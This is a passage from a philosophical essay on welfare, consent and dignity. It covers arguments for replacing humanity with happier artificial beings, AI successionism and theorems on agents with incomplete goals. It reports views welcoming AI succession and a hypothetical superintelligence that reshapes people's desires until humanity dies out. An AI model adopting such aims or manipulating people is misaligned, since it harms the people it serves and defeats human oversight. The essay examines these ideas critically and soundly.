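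The ruling is much more persuasive when the facts are uncertain, as they would be in practice. Pilots told the court that a fighter crew can see little inside another aircraft, and that judgments about a hijacker's aims would remain speculative until the end. In 2003 a man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a stolen light aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and landed after the authorities met his demands.

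Suppose that everyone on board will survive if the hijackers don't hit the tower. Shooting down the aircraft kills 100 people for certain, while holding fire kills 2,100 if the tower is hit and no one otherwise. Holding fire therefore leads to more expected deaths once the probability of a hit is above about 5%. If all the lives at stake are equally good, the welfare principle would require the minister to shoot down an aircraft that was 19 times as likely to land safely as to hit the tower.

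Presumed consent can lead to the same result as the welfare principle. Suppose someone had an equal chance of being any of the 2,100 people in the aircraft and the tower. Her risk of dying would be about 5% if the minister fired and p if he didn't. If she wanted only to stay alive, she would agree to the shooting whenever p was above that 5%, which is also when the welfare principle requires it. But the passenger in seat 14C knows she is in the aircraft, and she will probably survive if nobody shoots.

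## Replacing humans with beings who fare better

A minister who orders a hijacked aircraft shot down is trying to save people who already exist. The welfare principle can also require killing people to make room for others who do not exist yet, as it did with the man in the cottage, and it sets no limit on how many may be killed.

There are two ways to replace humanity. Someone could kill every human being and put other beings in their place, or people could stop having children and leave the world to successors they had built. The killing would go ahead regardless of what its victims wanted, whereas humanity could die out with everyone's agreement.

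### Killing everyone

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) describes two cases in which someone can painlessly kill everyone and replace them. In Suboptimal Earth, the replacements, which might be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, would increase total future welfare, perhaps only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world already contains no suffering, but the replacements would have a little more total welfare than the people living there. The welfare principle and traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, both imply that the killing is right in each case.

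If the aim is to maximise total welfare, our replacements need not fare better than we do, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose that 8 billion people have 40 units of welfare each, or 320 billion in total, and that the same resources could support 100 times as many artificial beings with 0.8 units each. Their total would be 800 billion × 0.8 = 640 billion, twice ours. In general, if there are n successors for every human and each has a fraction f of a human's welfare, replacing us raises the total whenever nf is greater than 1. Maximising average welfare instead would avoid this result, since the average would fall from 40 units to 0.8, but it would make it right to replace all 8 billion people with a single being who had 41 units.

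Knutsson uses his cases to defend negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that this theory would require a person to kill everyone if they could do so painlessly. Many of these critics have preferred traditional utilitarianism, which Knutsson argues is at least as vulnerable. Traditional utilitarianism sometimes requires killing everyone when negative utilitarianism forbids it, for example if our successors would suffer more than we do but have enough extra happiness to outweigh it. He adds that the killings people find easiest to accept prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a gunman. Killing people so that others can be happy has no such justification. The comparison is fair, but it does little to make negative utilitarianism attractive, since that theory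 would still require killing everybody in a paradise to prevent one mild headache.

One utilitarian reply is to accept the result and make it sound appealing. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a starry sky where every light is a blissful robot and asks why we should not make way for beings wiser and happier than ourselves. Tännsjö may have had a peaceful handover in mind, but people who had to die to bring this future about would gain nothing from it.

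Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never be the best available act, because anyone who tried might fail and might destroy the prospect of a good future along with the people. Knutsson agrees that a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best by traditional utilitarian standards. But he points out that advanced AI is one of the more feasible ways to kill everyone, and that it could also supply the replacements.

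Utilitarians can also follow Hare's advice and train people never to consider such killing. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right on the utilitarian view, and that it might be best for at least one person, such as a president or the head of a company, to be prepared to do it. If anyone should ever stop and calculate the consequences, they should surely do so when the stakes are this large.

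The grief and fear that murder usually causes also give less reason against replacing humans, because nobody is left to feel them if everyone dies painlessly and without warning. A utilitarian who condemns ordinary murder mainly for its effects on survivors therefore has a weaker objection to killing everyone this way than to killing one person with a large family.

Welfare alone does not forbid killing people to replace them with beings who fare better. The consent principle forbids it if even one person has not agreed to it. Dignity also forbids it, since no number of successors is equivalent to any of the people killed.

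### Beings who need very little

Artificial beings might be able to live well on far less than we need. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that would gain so much more from eating us than we would lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice us all to it.

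Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could be this efficient. Some concern cost and speed. Software is easy to copy, and a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Others concern how good the life is. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers could build minds that feel pleasure as intense as the pain of torture.

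Digital minds could also fare better than humans on theories of welfare other than hedonism. On preference theory, engineers could make minds whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied. A preference theorist might refuse to count such a silly desire, but engineers could instead give digital minds ordinary desires for love and achievement, which virtual reality could satisfy with few resources. On an objective-list theory, digital minds could fare better by knowing more than we do and being more loyal friends.

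*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates one being whose claims outweigh a human's with many beings whose claims do so only in combination. The distinction matters in the example of the 800 billion successors. Each of them has much less to gain than a human has to lose, so none has a stronger claim than the human, but the welfare principle still adds their claims together.

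Once super-beneficiaries exist, nobody has to kill anyone to replace humanity. Shulman and Bostrom observe that simple utilitarianism implies we should give them everything and let humanity perish as soon as we stop being useful. Even much milder principles could lead in that direction. Suppose a state pays everybody an equal basic income because most jobs have been automated, and digital minds qualify for it. As they multiply, each payment shrinks until a person can't afford food with it, though it still covers the cost of running a computer. If digital minds can vote, they will also soon have a majority.

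The consent principle offers little protection here because it covers only what people do to one another. It forbids the digital majority to seize a farmer's land, but it may permit them to stop paying a man who has no land, as it might permit a father to walk away from his baby. A believer in dignity can say that a state which starves its citizens to increase total welfare treats them as replaceable. But digital minds who were persons would also have a claim to support, and the principle of dignity does not settle how the state should divide its budget when it cannot keep everyone alive.

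Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The economy would be so large that humans could still be very rich. Yet the welfare principle forbids this compromise, because giving humans nothing would produce slightly more welfare. Shulman and Bostrom defend it on other grounds, including uncertainty about which moral theory is right and the need for the two sides to agree. They also consider designing digital minds to support the compromise, and ask whether engineering their consent in this way is objectionable.

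### Counting humanity as a group

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to protect humanity using only facts about welfare. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten artificial beings with 100 times as much welfare each, and finds that nearly every standard theory favours the exchange, including prioritarianism, which gives benefits more weight the worse off their recipients are. A prioritarian might add up the square roots of people's welfare, but the ten artificial beings would still count for more than the one human. In the example of the 800 billion barely happy successors, taking square roots raises their total from twice ours to about 14 times ours.

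Strong person-affecting views do resist the exchange, but Hong points out that they do not imply that a world without humans would be worse.

His own theory applies the extra weight to groups, by adding the square root of humanity's total welfare to the square root of the artificial beings' total. If humans get x% of resources and artificial beings get the remaining y%, which they use 1,000 times as efficiently, the value to maximise is √x + √(1000y). It is greatest when y is 1,000 times x, which gives humans about 0.1%. If the artificial beings were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom proposed.

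This repair is ingenious but has serious problems. The humans' share depends on the choice of formula, and taking logarithms instead of square roots would raise it to half. Hong also has to say which groups count. If every person is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism again, and if humans and artificial beings form a single group, it gives humanity no special protection. He holds that worlds with different groups in them cannot be compared, so that people cannot improve the world just by dividing it into more groups. He admits the odd result that creating a new group by oppressing people would not make the world worse.

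The theory also protects humanity but not particular people. If the only resources were those that now support 8 billion humans, 0.1% of those resources would support about 8 million. Hong allows that there may be objections to replacing us that don't concern welfare, but his theory alone gives no reason to spare the other humans.

### Dying out by choice

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues from five premises that humanity should bring about its own extinction so that artificial beings can have better lives.

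1. We will be able to make artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including the ability to feel joy and fall in love.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
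4. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans can.
5. Humans can die out in relative comfort.

Shiller supports the third premise by comparing it with one that most people accept, that we should not do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, such as by heating the planet to get richer. He thinks it is hard to explain why harming the future should be wrong if failing to benefit it is not. Because of the non-identity problem, neither leaves any particular future person worse off. Almost every large policy also does some harm in the distant future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

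He excludes force and suicide. People would die out because each generation had fewer children or none, and the last humans would have one another and their artificial descendants for company. He also does not say that anyone has a duty to take part. A right to decide about reproduction may leave couples free to have children, so he concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

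Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make our lives better. He replies that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, including neurotic insecurities about love, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right ones already. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy solvency more. The second objection is that we should improve human beings instead. He thinks it will be easier to design new minds than to improve existing ones, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add valuable variety to the world. He answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that if the species itself has some value, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it.

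The fifth premise is the weakest. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what they value. The antinatalist David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children, has suggested that a few more births might be justified to spare the last generation misery. Artificial companions might help, but many people want children of their own, and going without them is a considerable sacrifice.

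Suppose, however, that people come to see artificial beings as their children and everybody freely decides not to have human ones. The next generation of humans would have had 320 billion units of welfare. The artificial beings who replace them will have 640 billion, and the last humans lose 20 billion through loneliness and regret. W(die out) = 640 − 20 = 620 billion, while W(continue) = 320 billion, so dying out passes the welfare test. It also passes the consent test, because it does nothing to living people against their will and nothing at all to people who never exist. The joint principle therefore permits humanity to die out.

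The joint principle also forbids humanity to continue, since replacing humans would produce more welfare. Shiller would leave a couple free to have a baby, but under the joint principle they would act wrongly if the same resources could support happier machines. A defender could sensibly add a right to have children anyway, but neither test contains a right to do less good than one could.

In practice, some people would refuse to stop having children. Torres points out that the species could disappear without everyone's agreement, because a population that falls too low lacks the genetic diversity to recover. Estimates of the minimum viable population range from about 150 to 40,000 people. If 100 people kept having children after everyone else stopped, their descendants might still die out. They would have no complaint under the consent principle, since other people's childlessness is not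 something done to them.

Torres also imagines an artificial superintelligence persuading everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. If it did this with good arguments, the consent would be as valid as consent to anything else. But if it spent decades shaping people's desires until they no longer wanted children, whether they had validly consented would depend on which influences invalidate consent, and the consent principle gives no exact way to decide that.

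### What dignity forbids

Killing everyone would clearly violate human dignity, but it is hard to say whom people would wrong by freely dying out. The last generation would have agreed to it, and the children they might have had would never exist, so nobody would deny them the treatment that their worth requires. Someone who decides against having children also does not destroy or degrade the humanity in their own person, so Kant's duty to respect that humanity does not seem to forbid the choice.

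Kant based dignity on rational nature, not species, so artificial beings with that nature would have the same dignity as humans. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion by defending the principle that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experiences, it makes no moral difference whether they are made of flesh or silicon. On either view, a world of rational machines would contain as many beings with dignity as a human world with the same population. Even if only humans had dignity, it would protect each human who existed without requiring that humans continue to exist.

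Dignity does add protection for the successors. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to frequent deletion of obsolete digital minds so that newer ones can use their hardware. Under the welfare principle, deleting a mind this way is right whenever the newer mind fares better and nothing else would do more good. Our successors, however happy, could therefore be in the same position as the people in Suboptimal Paradise. If they have dignity, nobody may kill them to make room for newer minds.

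So no protection against dying out by choice is lost, because dignity did not clearly forbid it. Many people would still think it a terrible mistake, but they need to explain why without appealing to dignity.

### Other reasons to keep humanity

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, because it involves suffering or cuts lives short. On these views, nothing bad happens if everybody freely stops having children and nobody suffers. Contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules nobody could reasonably reject, can have the same implication, provided dying out does not harm anyone alive against their will. The joint principle only partly fits equivalence views, because under it what comes after us also matters.

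According to further-loss views, being extinct is bad in itself or because of what it prevents. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Others would mourn unfinished science, or the end of singing, jokes and family celebrations. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most condemn killing anybody to bring it about. Torres, who mostly accepts an equivalence view, notes that two people can agree we must prevent human extinction but mean different things by "humanity". If the word includes any descendants with our moral standing, someone could try to replace *Homo sapiens* with machines and sincerely claim to be saving humanity.

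In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examines what people want to preserve by imagining a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason but leaves the species alive. Most people would think that humanity had ended, which suggests that they care about what humans can do. But if only those abilities mattered, machines that reasoned, made music and flourished could carry humanity on without us. Bostrom accepts this, and the philosopher Toby Ord seems to as well. But Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account humanity would end if machines replaced us, whatever they achieved.

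Her definition shows that Bostrom and his opponents are trying to save different things. She recognises that it doesn't show human bodies are worth keeping. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe who does science or writes songs, it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. Shiller would answer that this kind of attachment also makes people favour their own race or sex. That objection is strong against someone who would harm a sentient machine because it wasn't human, but weaker against a couple who would rather raise a child than build a machine, because they can prefer this without thinking machines matter less.

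Another reason to keep humanity comes from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. A college might keep its old chapel although an architect could build a finer one on the site. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* sets out his three grounds: we can value something as the particular thing it is, we can value it for its relation to us, and we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to improve.

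The first of these resembles Kant's claim that nothing is equivalent to a person, but it extends to chapels and perhaps to a species. Unlike dignity, it can therefore give people a reason not to let humanity die out even if doing so would wrong nobody. It is also much weaker than dignity. Cohen's bias is not absolute, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how much it should count against other considerations. Someone who accepted it could still decide that a wonderful enough successor was worth the loss.

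Philosophers also disagree about whether Cohen's bias is an alternative to maximising value. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with two ways of justifying it and prefers a third, which he calls object-affecting conservatism. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist can explain many cases like Cohen's by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new chapel would then be worth less than it seemed because it lacked the old one's 400 years of prayer. Humanity also has a long history that no newly designed successor could have. But once that history is counted as part of the total value, enough happy successors will outweigh it, just as enough new lives outweighed one man's desire to live.

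### Who wants a successor

By 2025 some people who worked on AI were openly discussing whether AI should replace humans. The Center for Genetics and Society, which follows the politics of biotechnology, reposted an account of a symposium held that year called "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, wants advanced AI to become so powerful and wise that we "would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life in humanity's place. His podcast, The Trajectory, includes a long series of interviews about which posthuman minds would deserve to decide that future.

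Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another of Faggella's symposiums, held in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they did not necessarily agree with the views expressed there. Faggella called humanity a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether AI might carry it further. One researcher at a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Vox traces these ideas partly to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

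Some of these people want humans to merge with machines instead of disappearing, and few of them explain, as Shiller does, how the change could happen without force. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method in which AI systems learn from rewards, is more careful. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that some form of succession is inevitable because no single authority controls the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks we should be proud of this and can choose to see AI systems as our offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Patel thinks we should try to give AI good values, as we do with children.

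Among opponents of replacement, Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that we should not build superintelligence and should build other kinds of AI instead. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York symposium that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Pope Leo appeals directly to dignity in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that AI brings new forms of dehumanisation and that we have a duty to remain human. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people adopt successionism partly because contempt for humanity makes the prospect of losing it easier to bear, and quotes Faggella saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. Even if the explanation is right about some people, it does not answer Shiller's argument, which needs only the claim that lives could be better than ours.

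Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, rejects the conclusion without disputing the welfare figures. She would prefer a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if this happened more slowly and produced less total welfare. She compares succession to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees could complain about being sterilised, while Shiller's volunteers would have no such complaint. But she would still prefer our own descendants even if the chimpanzees had agreed to be sterilised.

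Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. That is hard to reconcile with his reasons for thinking succession is inevitable. If succession will happen because nobody can stop it, a person who objects can't prevent it by refusing, just as the man in the cottage couldn't while he was asleep.

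## Whether the vagueness of dignity holds protections that precise principles drop

The revisions to welfare and consent in earlier sections mostly became less exact as they protected more people. The rule against relying on consent one has engineered was fairly exact but also voided a happy engagement, while Bales's test required someone to judge whether a maker respected another being's agency. One explanation is that dignity protects people through its vagueness, so making it a precise principle removes some of the protection. Macklin and Pinker assume instead that vagueness is only a fault.

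### What people mean when they call dignity vague

A word can have a clear meaning and still have borderline cases. Keeping a slave plainly offends against dignity and asking a guest to wipe his feet doesn't, but people disagree about a carer who talks to an old woman in a sing-song voice, and learning more about the voice would not settle the disagreement. The terms proposed to replace "dignity" have borderline cases too. "Coerced" was hard to apply to the parents at Willowbrook, and nobody knows exactly how much a patient must understand to count as informed.

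Critics also complain that "dignity" has several senses. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, in *Is human dignity the ground of human rights?*, thinks they exaggerate. He defines dignity as a high place in some ranking, one that makes deference appropriate. A mayor can have it because of his office and lack it because of his behaviour. Den Hartogh mentions a young Muslim lawyer in the Netherlands who refused to stand when the judges came in, arguing that all human beings have equal dignity. Den Hartogh answers that they do as human beings, but that judges have a further dignity that comes with the job. Such confusions disappear once the speaker says which ranking he means.

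A different complaint is that people who appeal to dignity don't give their reasons. Den Hartogh imagines a man who, when asked why he is helping an old lady across a busy street, says that it is his duty. We learn that he thinks he has a strong reason, but not what it is. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls terms that work this way "buck-passing", and den Hartogh thinks dignity is one of them when people offer it as the ground of human rights. If someone has a right because she can suffer or govern herself, her dignity is not a further ground for it.

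The word "dignity" entered the Universal Declaration partly because it left open why people have rights. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, recounts that John Humphrey's first draft did not mention dignity, that René Cassin added it, and that Humphrey thought it contributed nothing. Eleanor Roosevelt defended it as an explanation of why people have rights, but the delegates had no shared explanation. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had advised negotiators to agree on prohibiting practices such as torture without trying to agree on why they were wrong. "Dignity" stood in for a shared theory, and each delegation could read its own theory into the word.

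Because the word "dignity" fits every theory, it was useful to people who needed a text they could all vote for. It does much less for a patient or a prisoner, because it can't settle a case on which the theories differ. Having several senses only causes confusion. If the word's vagueness protects anyone, it must do so in borderline cases, where somebody has to use judgment.

### Leaving room for judgment

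H. L. A. Hart, who objected that new preferences could outweigh old ones, also gave the best-known account of why rules have unclear edges. Suppose a council forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty open texture and explained it by our ignorance of the future. The council never thought of toy cars, so it never decided how much quiet it would give up for children's fun. When one turns up, somebody has to make that decision. Hart thought a rule rigid enough to prevent this would prejudge cases that nobody had yet looked at.

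Lawyers draw a related contrast between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they fit some cases badly. In 1927 Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver at a railway crossing who couldn't otherwise be sure no train was near had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the same court that this was often futile and sometimes dangerous, since the train might arrive while the driver was getting back into his seat. He returned to the standard of reasonable care and left juries to apply it.

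An open standard can also forbid practices that were accepted when it was written. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual" punishments since 1791. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which McCrudden discusses, the Supreme Court held that this ban forbids executing people for crimes they committed before turning 18, and one of the judges wrote of the country's "evolving understanding of human dignity". A list of forbidden punishments drawn up in 1791 would hardly have included such executions. But the protection depended on enough judges supporting it. In 1989 the same court, applying the same words, had allowed states to execute people for crimes they committed at 16 or 17.

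The welfare principle determines whether any possible act is wrong, including acts nobody foresaw. When the result seems monstrous, the principle gives that judgment no weight. This is the best argument for a vaguer standard such as dignity, which lets people wait to judge a case like the padded cage until they have seen it.

Kass (2008), in *Defending Human Dignity*, makes a similar argument about biotechnology. He thinks that in ordinary medicine and research, dignity mainly serves to stop the strong from abusing the weak. But people will choose to use many new biotechnologies on themselves, such as drugs that erase shameful memories or make someone happy without any love or achievement to be happy about. Kass argues that we can't decide whether to welcome these drugs using the usual principles of medical ethics (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), since the users consent and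 the drugs may be safe and available to all. His concern is the kind of people we become. He adds that taboos against incest, bestiality and cannibalism have little to do with liberty or equality, and exist to keep people from degrading themselves. The case of the dying man who agreed to let a stranger eat him gives this some support.

Kass admits that the term is "highly ambiguous", but he doesn't recommend leaving it that way. He separates the basic dignity of every living human being from the full dignity of someone who is flourishing, and illustrates the latter with a regiment of former slaves who sang as they marched to fight for the Union. He acknowledges that the two can conflict, for example when doctors keep a patient alive for years in a degraded condition, and he asks for prudence in such cases. He is therefore arguing for a richer standard than welfare or consent, and that standard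 would presumably be better if it were also clearer.

### Thick and thin accounts of value

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is thick because it conveys something about what happened as well as condemning it, while "wrong" is thin because it only condemns. People apply many thick concepts fairly consistently without being able to define them, and a defender of dignity might say that dignity, like cruelty, is one of these.

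*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point. It describes treating a person with dignity as a thick social practice, because it requires considerable knowledge of her situation, and a biometric scan as a thin technical act that confirms only her identity. A guard could correctly identify a prisoner by scanning her iris and still treat her abominably. The paper also calls dignity a "debate stopper", because people appeal to it to rule out, before weighing any benefits, any justification that treats someone as a mere means.

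This describes well how the German court used the word "dignity" in the aircraft case. But using the word to stop a debate is useful only if that debate should be stopped, and either side can try it. Leibo and colleagues also hold that a community confers the status of a person and the dignity that goes with it. But a despised minority most needs protection when its community is unwilling to confer that status.

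Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "thick" differently in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They criticise two common ways of telling AI systems and institutions what people value. One is to record preferences, which they consider too thin because a ranking contains no reasons. Someone who puts her career before her family has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure. The weaver who had stopped wanting a safer job raised the same problem. The other is to write values down in ordinary language, which is vague in much the way dignity is. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could support supplying them, refusing, or explaining the material. When organisers ask the public for its values, people often reply with slogans, and whoever controls the framing can decide what a slogan means.

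Edelman and colleagues' remedy is to give models of a person's values more structure, by recording why she holds them and how they fit together. In one method, participants consider how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. They describe what they would pay attention to when choosing their words to her, such as whether they were being kind, rather than just answering "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical. They use "thick" to mean richly specified, which is nearly the opposite of vague, so anyone who borrows their contrast to defend dignity needs to say in more detail what dignity requires.

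### When an exact goal leaves something out

A precise principle can leave out things that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical version of this worry. They had AI systems in mind, but their model fits any powerful agent with a fixed goal. In the model, people care about many features of the world, while the agent's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted feature slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in its goal, and do better by its own measure, so it would not yet have settled.

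Suppose the value of a life is V = √p + √s, where p is pleasure and s is self-direction, and there are 100 units to divide between them. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A life with 36 units of pleasure and 64 of self-direction has a value of 6 + 8 = 14. An agent told to maximise pleasure moves it to 100 and 0, where the value is 10 + 0 = 10. Pleasure has nearly tripled and the life has become worse. (A hedonist will say that s should not be in the formula. The example only shows what follows if it should.)

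Pursuing a partial goal can sometimes increase total value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and an agent pursues only happiness. If the agent starts with 3 units of each, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to about 4.25, because the starting point wasted resources. The life in the other example could also improve if it started with 9 units going to pleasure, 16 to self-direction and the remaining 75 unused. The pleasure-maximiser would then raise its value from 3 + 4 = 7 to 10.

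Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger theorem showing that the harm can be arbitrarily large, but it requires that some omitted feature can fall far enough and that value has no lower limit. V can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to V. Neth considers this a defect, since a partial goal can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

The agent went wrong because its goal was incomplete, so its failure doesn't show that we need a vague term like dignity to cover whatever an exact goal leaves out. Replacing "pleasure" with "a good life" would have helped only if the agent took a good life to include self-direction, and in that case the designer could have written self-direction into the goal.

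The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss support the same conclusion. One is to forbid the agent to change the features its goal omits. Self-direction then stays at 64 and the life keeps its value of 14. This is in effect a constraint, but it is hard to know which features to hold fixed, since the trouble began because nobody had listed them. The other remedy is for an overseer to watch what happens and replace the goal at regular intervals. That can work if the agent wastes nothing, does not change the world faster than she can react, and does not stop her from intervening. A court that revises its reading of dignity from case to case resembles this overseer, but every goal she gives the agent is exact. Her power to revise the goal is what helps, and a legislature can revise an exact rule too.

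Later work suggests that a complete list is not enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study goals that include every feature people care about but set the wrong trade-offs between them. Suppose the agent maximises 2p + s, where p is pleasure and s is self-direction. A unit of pleasure always counts double, so the agent again chooses 100 units of pleasure and 0 of self-direction. Cross and colleagues prove that every outcome in which no feature can rise without another falling results from some goal of this kind. This includes whichever of those outcomes people like least. The proof doesn't show that anyone is likely to adopt such a goal.

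*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concludes that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, because specifying a safe goal would take an impractical amount of information. The paper contrasts these goals with ones that judge the agent's actions directly, as constraints do.

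A defender of dignity should also be wary of the model because V treats self-direction as something to trade for pleasure. Kant denied that a person's worth has any rate of exchange, and the square-root formula gives it one. V is 14 when pleasure is 36 and self-direction is 64, and it peaks at about 14.14 when both are 50. So an agent with the complete and correct formula would take 14 units of self-direction from a woman who wanted to keep them, to raise V by 0.14.

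### Who decides what dignity requires

How well a vague standard like dignity protects people depends on who applies it. Kass concedes that both sides of the debate over assisted suicide invoke dignity. A woman with advanced cancer may need protection from a drawn-out death or from relatives who want her to die, and a judge can't determine which from the word "dignity" alone.

McCrudden found that courts share a minimal core idea of dignity. Every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the sake of individuals. This core excludes racial hierarchies and any doctrine that sacrifices people to the nation. He found no common conception beyond it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the state should guarantee the unemployed a basic level of welfare for the sake of their dignity, while judges in Hungary relied on dignity to question social rights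 that dated from communism. When a Canadian province paid people under 30 benefits below the poverty line as part of a scheme to get them into work, Canada's Chief Justice thought that this promoted their dignity by encouraging them to support themselves.

Even a single court can invoke dignity on both sides of an issue. In 1975 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court linked dignity to the life of the foetus and struck down a law that had relaxed restrictions on abortion. In 1993 it recognised that the pregnant woman's dignity was also at stake and balanced her rights against the duty to protect the unborn. McCrudden concludes that dignity gives judges more discretion, which is one of its attractions for them. He admits that he drew his evidence from hard cases, where one would expect judges to disagree.

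Mahlmann (2013), in *The Good Sense of Dignity*, thinks the content of dignity is clearer than the charge of vagueness suggests. In his view, theories and court decisions converge to a surprising degree on the idea that nobody may turn a person into an instrument or an object. Enslaved people who had never had the chance to read Kant understood this idea and wrote powerfully about it. Mahlmann uses it against Kant, who defended denying women the vote, and against German judgments from 2007 that cited society's interest in procreation to justify treating gay couples less favourably. He thinks that reasoning makes people a means to the survival of the species.

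These are good arguments, but they work because the ban on using people is definite enough to condemn something, not because dignity is vague. McCrudden can accept the ban and reply that judges disagree about what counts as using someone. A German court, for example, thought that a peep show treated a woman who performed in it willingly as an object.

The greater danger is that a word as open as "dignity" can be used to remove protections people already have. Den Hartogh warns that if rights exist only to serve dignity, dignity must take priority whenever the two conflict, and officials can then always use it as an excuse to limit rights, as the mayor did when he banned dwarf-throwing. Den Hartogh also lists practices that legal instruments have forbidden in the name of dignity, including testing embryos to find one that could later donate marrow to a sibling with Fanconi anaemia, a disease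 that can destroy the bone marrow. That ban could lead to a sick child's death, even though an open standard is supposed to handle unforeseen cases like this well.

### Accounts that are definite without being about welfare or consent

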